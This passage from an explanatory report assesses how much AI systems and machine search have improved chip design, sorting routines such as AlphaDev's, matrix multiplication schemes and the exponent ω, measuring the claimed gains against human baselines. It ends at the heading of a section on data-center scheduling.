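BOOM also had more room to improve than a commercial processor. Cui and colleagues write that small academic teams can't implement decades of industrial improvements, and that the agents took their features from existing research. So the agents mostly caught up with known practice, and did so very quickly. Some of the gain came from fixing faults in the original design, such as memory requests that queued because they shared an identification number.

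The choice of baseline matters even more for a new kind of processor. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a design that a start-up says delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, which runs instructions strictly in the order the program lists them. Such cores are simple and often power-efficient, so the comparison isn't unreasonable, but it doesn't show how Frostbite compares with the most efficient processors on sale. The start-up hadn't manufactured the chip when it made the claim. The advantage falls to 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned, so software tuning accounts for part of the 4.59 figure.

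### Agents still fail most complete design tasks

Benchmarks count failures as well as the kind of successful changes that companies report. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each running from a specification to a physical layout. Separate programs checked whether each final design worked and met its electrical and physical requirements. Only 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones passed. The agents had trouble handling interactions between design stages and repairing faults that the tools had already diagnosed. They also lost working versions and earlier gains. The successful runs did achieve substantial improvements.

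The result was even lower on another benchmark, from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

These failure rates are consistent with the results from OpenAI and AMD, because rewriting one block is easier than designing a whole circuit. A company can also run many attempts, keep the best one that passes its checks, and return to the original block if none is better, so a bad edit wastes only some computing time. A high failure rate matters much more when an agent has to deliver a complete chip without engineers to catch its mistakes.

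### From a block to a chip

In *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, Ferreira (2026) misreported AMD's improvement of "up to 14%" on certain blocks as 14% for the whole processor. The whole chip must have improved by less than 14% unless every block improved by that much.

The reduction in total chip area depends on how much of the chip each unit occupies. OpenAI hasn't published those shares for Jalapeño, but if the standard cells of the vector unit originally took up 10% of the chip and those of the matrix unit 20%, savings of 13% and 10% would make the chip 3.3% smaller (0.10 × 13% + 0.20 × 10%). The reported percentages exclude memory arrays, which can fill much of a modern chip. But compute units repeat many times across an AI chip, so one good edit saves area in every copy.

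Nvidia's adders are a more extreme case. A Hopper processor has 80 billion transistors. If each of the 13,000 AI-designed circuits has about 5,000 transistors (a rough guess), together they make up less than 0.1% of the chip. Making them all 25% smaller would reduce the chip's area by about 0.02%.

A smaller circuit doesn't automatically make a chip faster. Designers can fill the freed space with more compute units, but these help only if the memory can supply data fast enough and the chip stays within its power limit. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does more AI work per unit of power than existing hardware and responds faster. Most of that advantage probably comes from larger design decisions. Jon Peddie Research points to processor cores with their own local caches, which reduce delays that other AI chips hide by processing more requests at once. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis credits HBM4,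 a new generation of fast memory, with making the chip comparable to flagship processors from Nvidia and AMD.

Language models improved Jalapeño's software more than its circuits. According to Jon Peddie Research, some AI-written kernels (small, heavily used routines) ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the existing human-written versions. But the human-written kernels were far from mature, because programmers had had little time to tune code for a new chip.

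## How much faster are machine-discovered sorting routines?

Programmers have been refining sorting algorithms since the 1950s, so sorting is a far more mature problem than writing the first kernels for a new AI chip. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaDev, a reinforcement-learning system, had made part of a widely used sorting library up to 70% faster for lists of five items, but typically only about 1% faster for lists of about 260,000 items.

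### Why libraries have special code for a few items

Many standard libraries sort large arrays with a version of quicksort. Quicksort picks one value, the pivot, and moves smaller items to one side of it and larger ones to the other. It repeats this within each side until the pieces are short enough for a simpler routine to sort. A large array breaks into thousands of these short pieces, so the simpler routine runs very often.

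The obvious way to sort three numbers is to use if-statements to swap pairs that are out of order. A modern processor predicts the outcome of each if-statement so that it can start on later instructions early. With random data the prediction is often wrong, and the processor has to discard the work that depended on it. A *branchless* routine avoids these predictions by running the same instructions in the same order for any input. It uses conditional moves, which copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

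Branchless routines usually follow a *sorting network*, a fixed list of pairs to compare and swap if they are out of order. Sorting three items takes three compare-and-swap steps. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) shows that each step takes four instructions on the x86 processors found in most servers: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Loading the three numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more instructions, for a total of 18.

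The technique predates 2023. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* that sorting networks offer no real advantage in the number of comparisons and swaps. But using the networks made quicksort significantly faster in practice, because modern processors handle branchless code well.

### Programming as a game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that writes programs in assembly language, in which each line is a single processor instruction. The task is set up as a single-player game in which each move adds an instruction to the end of the program. The player sees the program so far and the values it leaves in memory and the processor's registers when run on a set of test inputs. The reward depends on how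 correctly the program sorts those inputs and on its speed, which the system either measures or estimates from the number of instructions.

AlphaDev chooses its moves much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, does. A neural network suggests promising instructions and predicts how correct and how fast the finished program will be. A tree search uses these predictions to explore possible continuations, and the network then learns to imitate the search's choices. Because the network predicts speed, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took up to two days on Google's TPUs.

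Sorting a few items suits this method because a computer can test a routine completely. The routine only compares its inputs with each other, so their exact values don't matter. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties, and a routine that handles all 13 is correct for any three numbers.

### One instruction fewer

AlphaDev's routine for three items has 17 instructions instead of 18. The sorting network for three numbers A, B and C first orders B and C so that B ≤ C. It then compares A with C, and the larger of the two is the largest of all three. The last step compares the smaller of the two with B to find the smallest number and the middle one.

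The usual code copies S into another register before the last step. AlphaDev leaves out this copy and uses the register that still contains A. If B ≤ S, then B is the smallest number, and a conditional move puts it in that register. If S < B, then S must be A, because B ≤ C, so the register already contains the smallest number. For example, if A = 2, B = 3 and C = 8, then S is 2, which is already in the register.

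Ullrich and Hack point out that ordinary compiler optimizations can't remove this instruction, because doing so requires reasoning about what the earlier comparison established. But the instruction took little work to execute, because a modern processor can carry out such a copy by relabeling registers, without using an arithmetic unit.

AlphaDev also wrote variable-length routines, which accept any number of items up to a maximum.

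| Routine | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 | not listed |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 | not listed |
| Exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 | not listed |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

The running times come from separate searches that optimized measured speed instead of length, so the fastest programs may not be the shortest ones.

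The variable-length routines became much shorter because AlphaDev found a way to reuse code. The human benchmark for up to four items contains a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three items and then uses a simplified routine to put the fourth in place, if there is one.

Program length is an unreliable guide to the speed of these routines. Among routines that sort a fixed number of items, shorter programs were almost always faster, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and running time. But among routines that sort up to five items, longer programs tended to be faster (correlation −0.68). The 4–6% reductions in measured time are therefore more informative than the 36–45% reductions in length. These gains are also over a strong baseline, because the human benchmarks already used sorting networks.

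### From 70% to 1%

The team translated the routines for three, four and five items into C++ and added them to libc++, the standard library of the LLVM compiler project. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for five items and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. Their supplementary tables give results for three processors and three types of number, or nine cases for each array size:

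| Items in the array | Median reduction in time | Range over nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 49% to 67% |
| 5 | 71% | 59% to 79% |
| 16 | 4.6% | −2.1% to 10.8% |
| 1,024 | 2.0% | −0.5% to 4.8% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | −1.2% to 2.8% |

Negative values mean the new code was slower. The 1.7% figure comes from one case, 32-bit integers on an ARM processor. The 70% figure is typical for sorting five items, and the best case was 79%.

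A 70% reduction in running time makes the code more than three times as fast, far more than removing a few fast instructions could achieve. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the new shortcut. Ullrich and Hack's measurements suggest that nearly all of the gain came from removing the branches. In their test on three random numbers, a routine with if-statements took 27.7 milliseconds and AlphaDev's took 6.7. A simple hand-written C++ routine, which the compiler turned into branchless code, took 6.6.

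The gain shrinks on large arrays because the small routines take up little of the total sorting time. Splitting 262,144 items into pieces of about four takes around 16 rounds, each of which goes through the whole array, and the small routines run only at the end. By Amdahl's law, if their time fell by 70% and the total fell by 1%, they had been taking only about 1.4% of the total. The gain was already below 5% at 16 items, probably because libc++ mostly uses insertion sort instead for pieces of that size.

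Small arrays may matter at least as much as large ones, however. The documentation of djbsort (2026), a fast sorting library, cites a measurement by Lukas Bergdoll from a job that compiled 60 software packages. One sorting function spent about half its time on arrays of 20 items or fewer. In a program like that, better routines for small arrays could speed up the sorting by more than 1%, though the gain for the whole system would be much smaller.

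The gain also depends on how the larger sort uses the small routines. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines for three to eight items inside quicksort. With these routines, quicksort ran about 1.25 times as fast on 10,000 random items, but the advantage shrank for larger arrays. With only the routines for three to five items, the speedup was negligible.

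### Adoption and hashing

Gelmi (2022) submitted the code to LLVM as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* in January 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. It was the first change to these routines in over a decade. DeepMind presented this as a sign that the routines were hard to improve, but it could equally mean that nobody had tried very hard. Branchless sorting had been in the research literature for years, and Highway's *Vectorized and performance-portable Quicksort* notes that as late as June 2023, another conventional algorithm, pdqsort, could be about twice as fast as LLVM's sort. LLVM's code was well behind the best known methods, even though sorting was a mature problem.

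During the review, an LLVM reviewer asked whether the new routines would slow down sorts that use complicated comparison functions. The library now uses branchless code only where the data type and the comparison are simple. *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) reorganized the surrounding code but kept the branchless versions, and later libc++ source code still contains AlphaDev's shortcut.

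AlphaDev also improved a hashing function, which turns data such as a user name into a short code that a program can look up quickly. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the new version is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, but doesn't report how much it speeds up hashing overall. Google released the new version in Abseil, an open-source C++ library.

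AlphaDev made a larger gain on a routine that decodes numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. Its version took 67% less time on single values. As with very short sorts, the existing code contained branches and the new code doesn't. In another test, AlphaDev beat a human solution to a programming-contest problem by 12%. Its program was more than twice as long, but it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

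### Faster routines from a notebook computer

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. Within weeks, Neri published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), a branchless one with 15 instructions and one with 14 that uses a loop. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed the 17-instruction minimum, but only for programs built from copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Neri had used other instructions, which AlphaDev's search space apparently didn't include.

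Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that took 6–22% less time than AlphaDev's, depending on the processor and compiler. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. The speed advantage is less certain than the instruction counts, because Ullrich and Hack found Neri's code slightly slower than AlphaDev's when sorting just three items and slightly faster when used inside quicksort.

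Ullrich and Hack then found better routines without machine learning. Their program builds candidates one instruction at a time and tracks what each does to every possible ordering of the input. It discards candidates that have the same effect as another, or that have made too little progress toward sorting every ordering. The search took 0.1 seconds for three items, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five on a notebook computer. AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17.5 hours for the same sizes on far more powerful hardware.

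For three items, the search found all 5,602 of the shortest programs, so Ullrich and Hack could time each one. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, although all have the same number of instructions. The fastest took 13% less time than AlphaDev's routine, and for five items the best program they sampled took 8% less. When the three-item routines were used inside quicksort, the advantage fell to 3.6%. These figures may slightly overstate the gains, because they come from the best of thousands of noisy timings.

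AlphaDev's search still had value. Ullrich and Hack tried a wide range of existing program-synthesis tools, and none could produce a routine for sorting four items, even with a week on a large computer. Their own search uses shortcuts specific to sorting, whereas AlphaDev could also handle branching programs and the decoding of numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had found that a simpler random search could match AlphaDev on the fixed-length routines if it started from a good human program, but it did worse on the variable-length ones.

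Little published evidence shows how well today's language models would do at this task. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (March 2025) used sorting routines as an example of work that is very hard for them, but models have improved a great deal since then. Sorting routines can also be scored quickly, reliably and automatically, which a program-evolving system needs.

### Sorting many numbers at once

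Changing the type of instruction helped more than finding a better arrangement of the old ones. Processors also have *vector instructions*, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Some of these find the smaller or larger of two values directly, so a compare-and-swap step takes three instructions instead of four. Ullrich and Hack compared the resulting routines:

| Items | Best routine with conditional moves | Standard network with min/max instructions | Best min/max routine found by search |
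|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.80 ms | 5.29 ms | 4.57 ms |
| 4 | 9.48 ms | 8.12 ms | 7.00 ms |
| 5 | 14.84 ms | 12.23 ms | 10.66 ms |

A textbook sorting network with the new instructions took 9–18% less time than the best routine the search had found with the old instructions. Searching with the new instructions then cut the time by another 13–14%.

The gains are much larger when engineers use vector instructions for the whole sort, including the splitting that takes up most of the time. Blacher, Giesen and colleagues (2022) describe this method in *Vectorized and performance-portable Quicksort*. The processor compares a group of numbers, such as 16, with the pivot in one operation. It then uses another instruction twice, to write the smaller numbers side by side at one end of the array and the rest at the other end. It doesn't have to guess the result of each comparison.

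Google's announcement of the same work (2022) reports that the new code sorted a million 32-bit numbers at 1,123 megabytes per second on an Intel processor, compared with 58 for the standard library. This made it about 19 times as fast, a 95% reduction in time. For larger numbers, it was about 9 times as fast. Intel engineers wrote a similar library, and Phoronix's *Intel Releases x86-simd-sort 2.0 With Faster AVX-512 Sorting, New Algorithms* reports that this library made sorting 10 to 17 times as fast in NumPy, a popular package for numerical computing.

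These gains look large partly because the standard library was a weak baseline. Google's code was only 14% faster than the best earlier vectorized sort for an older set of vector instructions. The program in *A Novel Hybrid Quicksort Algorithm Vectorized using AVX-512 on Intel Skylake* (2017) similarly sorted large arrays 4 times as fast as the standard C++ library but only 1.4 times as fast as Intel's own tuned library. Most of the available improvement came from methods that specialists already had but ordinary libraries hadn't adopted.

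Library maintainers had practical reasons to wait before adopting vectorized sorts. Blacher and colleagues explain that vector instructions differ between processors, few programmers know them well, and earlier vectorized sorts each worked on only one family of chips. These sorts also handle only numbers, while a standard library has to sort any kind of data by any rule. But AlphaDev's routines are also limited to simple data, so for many of the same arrays a vectorized sort could have replaced them and saved far more time. AlphaDev could not have found this improvement, because its developers had set it to improve the last step of the sort using ordinary instructions.

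## How much have machines improved matrix multiplication?

Matrix multiplication is at least as mature a problem as sorting, and far more computing time depends on it because it makes up most of the arithmetic in AI models. From 2022 to 2025, machine searches typically cut the number of multiplications for small matrices by 1–5%. In late 2026, OpenAI's models settled how fast the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and that rate is well below the best bound people had reached since 1969. Very little of this has made computers multiply matrices faster.

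### Strassen's seven products

To find one entry of the product of two matrices, the ordinary method multiplies a row of the first by a column of the second, term by term, and adds up the results. For 2×2 matrices that takes 8 multiplications, and for N×N matrices it takes N³. Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2×2 case with seven in 1969. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, gives the scheme for C = AB:

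| Seven products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For c₁₂, the two products add up to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave the right answer.

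The scheme saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worth using on single numbers. It is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. Multiplying two blocks that are 1,000 wide takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes a million additions. The same scheme can then be applied to each of the seven block products, using smaller blocks each time.

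Suppose a scheme multiplies n×n matrices with r multiplications. Matrices of width N = nᵏ allow k levels of recursion, which take rᵏ multiplications, or N to the power log_n(r). The additions don't change this exponent as long as r is larger than n². Strassen's scheme has an exponent of log₂(7), or about 2.807, compared with 3 for the ordinary method. The lowest exponent that any family of schemes can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω.

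### Schemes as sums of tensors

A computer search needs a precise target, which here is a *tensor*, a three-dimensional array of numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the array is 16×16×16 for 4×4 matrices. One direction lists the entries of A, another the entries of B, and the third the entries of C. The array has a 1 wherever a product of two entries contributes to an entry of C and a 0 everywhere else.

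Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to three lists of coefficients. Two give the sums to be multiplied, and the third gives the entries of C that use the result. Multiplying the three lists together produces an array called a rank-one tensor. A scheme with r multiplications is correct exactly when its r rank-one tensors add up to the full tensor. The smallest possible r is the tensor's *rank*.

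A program can easily check a 4×4 scheme by comparing the 4,096 entries of the sum with the target, but finding a scheme with 48 multiplications is hard because its 2,304 unknown coefficients must satisfy 4,096 equations at once.

### AlphaTensor and the flip graph

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a forerunner of AlphaDev, turned the search into a single-player game (Fawzi et al., 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*). The game starts with the full tensor, and each move subtracts one rank-one tensor. Each move stands for one multiplication, so the player tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible.

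AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) needed when Strassen's scheme is applied twice. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. More terms cancel there because adding a number is the same as subtracting it. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did no better than 49 on this size, though it improved the schemes for several rectangular sizes.

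Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians, beat one of AlphaTensor's records within days, with a 5×5 scheme modulo 2 that used 95 multiplications instead of 96. They developed the approach into the *flip graph*, a network of correct schemes in which each link is a small change that keeps the scheme correct. The basic change applies when two rank-one tensors share a factor u:

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

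The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the lists together as described above. Both sides have the same total and number of terms, so a flip alone doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. But a random series of flips sometimes produces two terms that share two factors, which can merge into one and save a multiplication. When the search gets stuck, Perminov's version deliberately adds a term to make new flips possible.

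A flip needs only a few additions, and the method has no neural network to train. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) describes how later versions of the method kept improving the 5×5 record. One version searches only schemes with certain symmetries, which makes the search much smaller, and it also improved the 6×6 record.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Multiplications | Reduction | Found with |
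|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 → 47 | 4.1% | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 → 96 | 2.0% | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 5×5 | modulo 2 | 96 → 95 | 1.0% | Flips, 2022 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 → 76 | 5.0% | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 5×5 | any | 97 → 93 | 4.1% | Flip graph with symmetry |
| 6×6 | any | 160 → 153 | 4.4% | Flip graph with symmetry |
| 4×4 | complex | 49 → 48 | 2.0% | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |

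### From 49 to 48

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system, to evolve a program that searches for matrix multiplication schemes. The starting version used an ordinary gradient method to adjust the coefficients until the rank-one tensors nearly added up to the target. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers to get an exact scheme, and the researchers prompted the language model for programs whose coefficients would already be close to whole numbers. Of 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short on 2. Its 4×4 scheme needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. An outsider expanded the formula with computer algebra and got the correct matrix product, according to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*.

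Novikov and colleagues presented the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. The words "in this setting" matter, because AlphaTensor already had 47 modulo 2, and because a method from the 1960s also needs only 48 multiplications if the entries are plain numbers. Shmuel Winograd's trick rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The last two products depend only on a row of A or only on a column of B, so the program can compute them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of C needs two new multiplications, and each of the four rows of A and four columns of B needs two more, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46. But the identity assumes that x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices. These schemes therefore can't be applied recursively to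 blocks, so their savings don't compound. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be, so its claim to novelty is correct for recursive use, which is the case that matters in theory.

Complex coefficients are a drawback when the matrices contain real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme into an equivalent one that uses fractions instead and works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) covers such conversions more generally.

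Going from 49 to 48 multiplications lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. One level of recursion saves 2% of the multiplications, and the six levels possible for a matrix of width 4,096 save 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12%. The saving is smaller as a share of the ordinary method's count, which is 68.7 billion multiplications at that size. Full recursion needs 13.8 billion with Strassen's scheme and 12.2 billion with the 48-multiplication scheme, so Strassen removed 80% of the multiplications in 1969 and the 2025 improvement raised this to 82%. These counts leave out the additions and the time spent moving data, and practical programs stop after a few levels because small blocks run faster with the ordinary method.

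### Small matrices in 2026

Researchers still often improve the records for unusual sizes. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) searched all 680 rectangular formats with dimensions from 2 to 16 and improved the best known schemes for 207 of them. The search moves between formats by adding or removing a row or column, and builds large schemes by combining small ones. It brought the number of known schemes with an exponent below Strassen's to 52. Since one paper could improve 30% of the formats, most of them had probably received little attention before.

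The 3×3 case is a much better test of a mature problem. Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, and no one has found one with fewer. Perminov's newer dataset contains 62,029 essentially different schemes with 23 multiplications and none with 22. A recent proof shows that 23 is the minimum for schemes with integer coefficients, but schemes with fractional coefficients might still need only 21 or 22.

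Researchers have made more progress on the additions. Laderman's scheme used 98, and later work on other 23-multiplication schemes has reduced this to 55, or 51 if the matrices are first converted to another form. The ordinary method for 3×3 matrices uses 27 multiplications but only 18 additions, so even the improved schemes are worthwhile only when the entries are large blocks.

### The exponent is 9/4

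The exponent describes very large matrices, and by 2025 people had been lowering it for more than half a century:

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Gradient descent and AlphaEvolve |
| October 2026 | 2.371159 | Structured optimization |
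| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

All the improvements in the 40 years before 2026 used the laser method, according to Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. By then the method had become a numerical problem in which any valid set of parameters proves an upper bound on the exponent ω, and better parameters lower that bound. Dupont and colleagues, who include two of the leading human experts on the exponent, rewrote the problem to run on parallel hardware, which let them go one level deeper and tune 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000. Their gradient search supplied about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the search program supplied the rest. Together they lowered the bound by only 0.000162. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026)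 then lowered it by another 0.000018.

OpenAI's proof that ω ≤ 9/4 starts from polynomial multiplication and is only 13 pages long (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). It does not use the laser method. The proof was non-constructive, showing that such algorithms exist without giving one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned it into an explicit recursion like Strassen's.

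Pass's central step computes c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications. Suppose a program must multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. It forms the differences Pᵢ − zPᵢ₊₁ for i from 1 to c, where z is the variable, and multiplies each by A. When it shifts these results and adds them, the middle terms cancel and leave AP₁ − zᶜAP_{c+1}. If c is large enough, these two products don't overlap, so the program can read off AP₁ and then recover the others. Pass also uses the empty gap between them to carry part of one more product. The drawback is that each encoded polynomial is one coefficient longer.

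Repeating the step in many variables, and applying it to rows, columns and the inner dimension in turn, gives every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, below the record people had reached by 2025. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it falls toward 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the result to every number system and proves that no combination of the construction's ingredients gives a lower exponent. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) works out an explicit version.

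In November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A faster algorithm could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI also wrote the proof that ω = 9/4 in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside rebuild passed two separate checking programs.

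In 2025 the existing bound was 0.121 above the true value, which is now known. People had lowered the bound by only 0.004 in the previous 35 years. Dupont and colleagues closed 0.13% of the 0.121 gap, and OpenAI closed all the rest within about two months. Tuning the laser method with far more computing power achieved almost nothing by comparison, because the large gain was outside that search space.

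The result also shows that experts can overestimate how much improvement is possible. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, the lowest conceivable value, since the product has N² entries to write down. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this, though he saw no strong argument for it. If ω were 2, the possible improvement over the 2025 bound would have been three times as large.

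None of this speeds up matrix multiplication in practice. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous, so it would beat simpler methods only on matrices far too large for any computer. The earlier laser-method records have the same problem.

### Fast schemes on real hardware

Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether AlphaTensor could save time instead of multiplications. They rewarded it for schemes that multiplied matrices of width 8,192 quickly on a particular chip. The best ones were 8.5% faster on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and 10.3% faster on Google's second-generation TPU than the ordinary method run by each chip's standard software. On the V100, that software was Nvidia's own heavily tuned library, which is a strong baseline for practical purposes. But Strassen's scheme applied twice also beat the library, by a smaller margin, so only part of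 the speedup came from the machine's discoveries. The schemes were also specific to their chips, and one tuned for the TPU did less well on the graphics processor.

Those speedups cut the running time by about 8% and 9%. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor never got below 49 multiplications for 4×4 blocks, compared with 64 in the standard method, so the schemes saved at most 23% of the multiplications. Well over half of that saving was lost, mainly to the extra additions and the data they move.

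On newer chips the additions are a bigger obstacle. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its main memory. At those peak rates, the ordinary method takes about 1.1 milliseconds for matrices of width 8,192, and one level of Strassen's scheme would save an eighth of that, or 0.14 milliseconds. The 18 block additions would take about 0.54 milliseconds if each read its inputs from main memory and wrote its result back. By this rough calculation, the scheme breaks even only at a width of about 32,000. The same calculation for the older V100 with 32-bit numbers gives about 4,000. Programmers can lower the threshold by merging many of the additions into data transfers that the multiplication needs anyway, but chips' arithmetic speed has long been growing faster than their memory speed, which raises it.

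Fast schemes also lose accuracy. Suppose a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000,000, so the correct value of c₁₂ is 1. Strassen's scheme computes m₃ = 1 − 100,000,000 = −99,999,999, but a 32-bit floating-point number can't hold that many digits and rounds it to −100,000,000. Adding m₅ = 100,000,000 then gives 0, while the ordinary method gives 1. Such extreme cases are rare, and the errors are often tolerable after one or two levels. But they grow with each further level, and a general-purpose library has to work for users who never check the accuracy of their results.

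Vendors' libraries mostly keep the ordinary method because the fast schemes need extra memory for intermediate results and fit awkwardly with matrices of odd shapes, and because modern chips have circuits built specifically for ordinary multiplication of small blocks. Many machine-found schemes also use fractions or large integers as coefficients, which Perminov counts as a further drawback for hardware. Nvidia's library does include one old trick as a standard option. It can multiply complex matrices with three real multiplications instead of four, for a gain of up to 25% according to its documentation.

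Machine search has had more success with a narrower task, multiplying a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), which is common in statistics. The result is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only about half of it. In *XXᵀ Can Be Faster* (2025), Rybin and colleagues combined machine learning with conventional optimization to find a scheme called RXTX. It splits the matrix into 4×4 blocks and needs 8 smaller products of the same kind plus 26 general ones. If Strassen's scheme handles the general products, RXTX takes 26/41, or 63.4%, of the work of a general multiplication. The best earlier method needed two-thirds, so the saving is about 5%. In a test on a conventional processor with matrices of width 6,144, RXTX took about 9% less time than the standard library routine. Flip-graph researchers soon found a scheme that lowers the fraction to 8/13,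 or 61.5%.

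## What is left to gain in heavily tuned software and data centers?

Programmers have sped up matrix multiplication far more by fitting the program to the machine than by reducing the number of multiplications. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) started with a plain Python program that took about seven hours to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast. They then spread the work over all the processor's cores, kept data close to the arithmetic units and used vector instructions. The final version took 0.41 seconds, making it more than 60,000 times as fast as the Python program.

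A lot of ordinary software resembles the early versions, often for good reasons. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) lists correctness, reliability and maintainability among the properties that can matter more than performance. Tuned software has much less room to get faster. The 0.41-second version already ran at about 40% of the processor's peak arithmetic rate, so the same calculation could run at most 2.5 times as fast on that machine. The programs that manage large data centers and train AI models are mostly tuned like this, because wasted computing time costs their owners money.

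### A scheduling rule for Google's data centers

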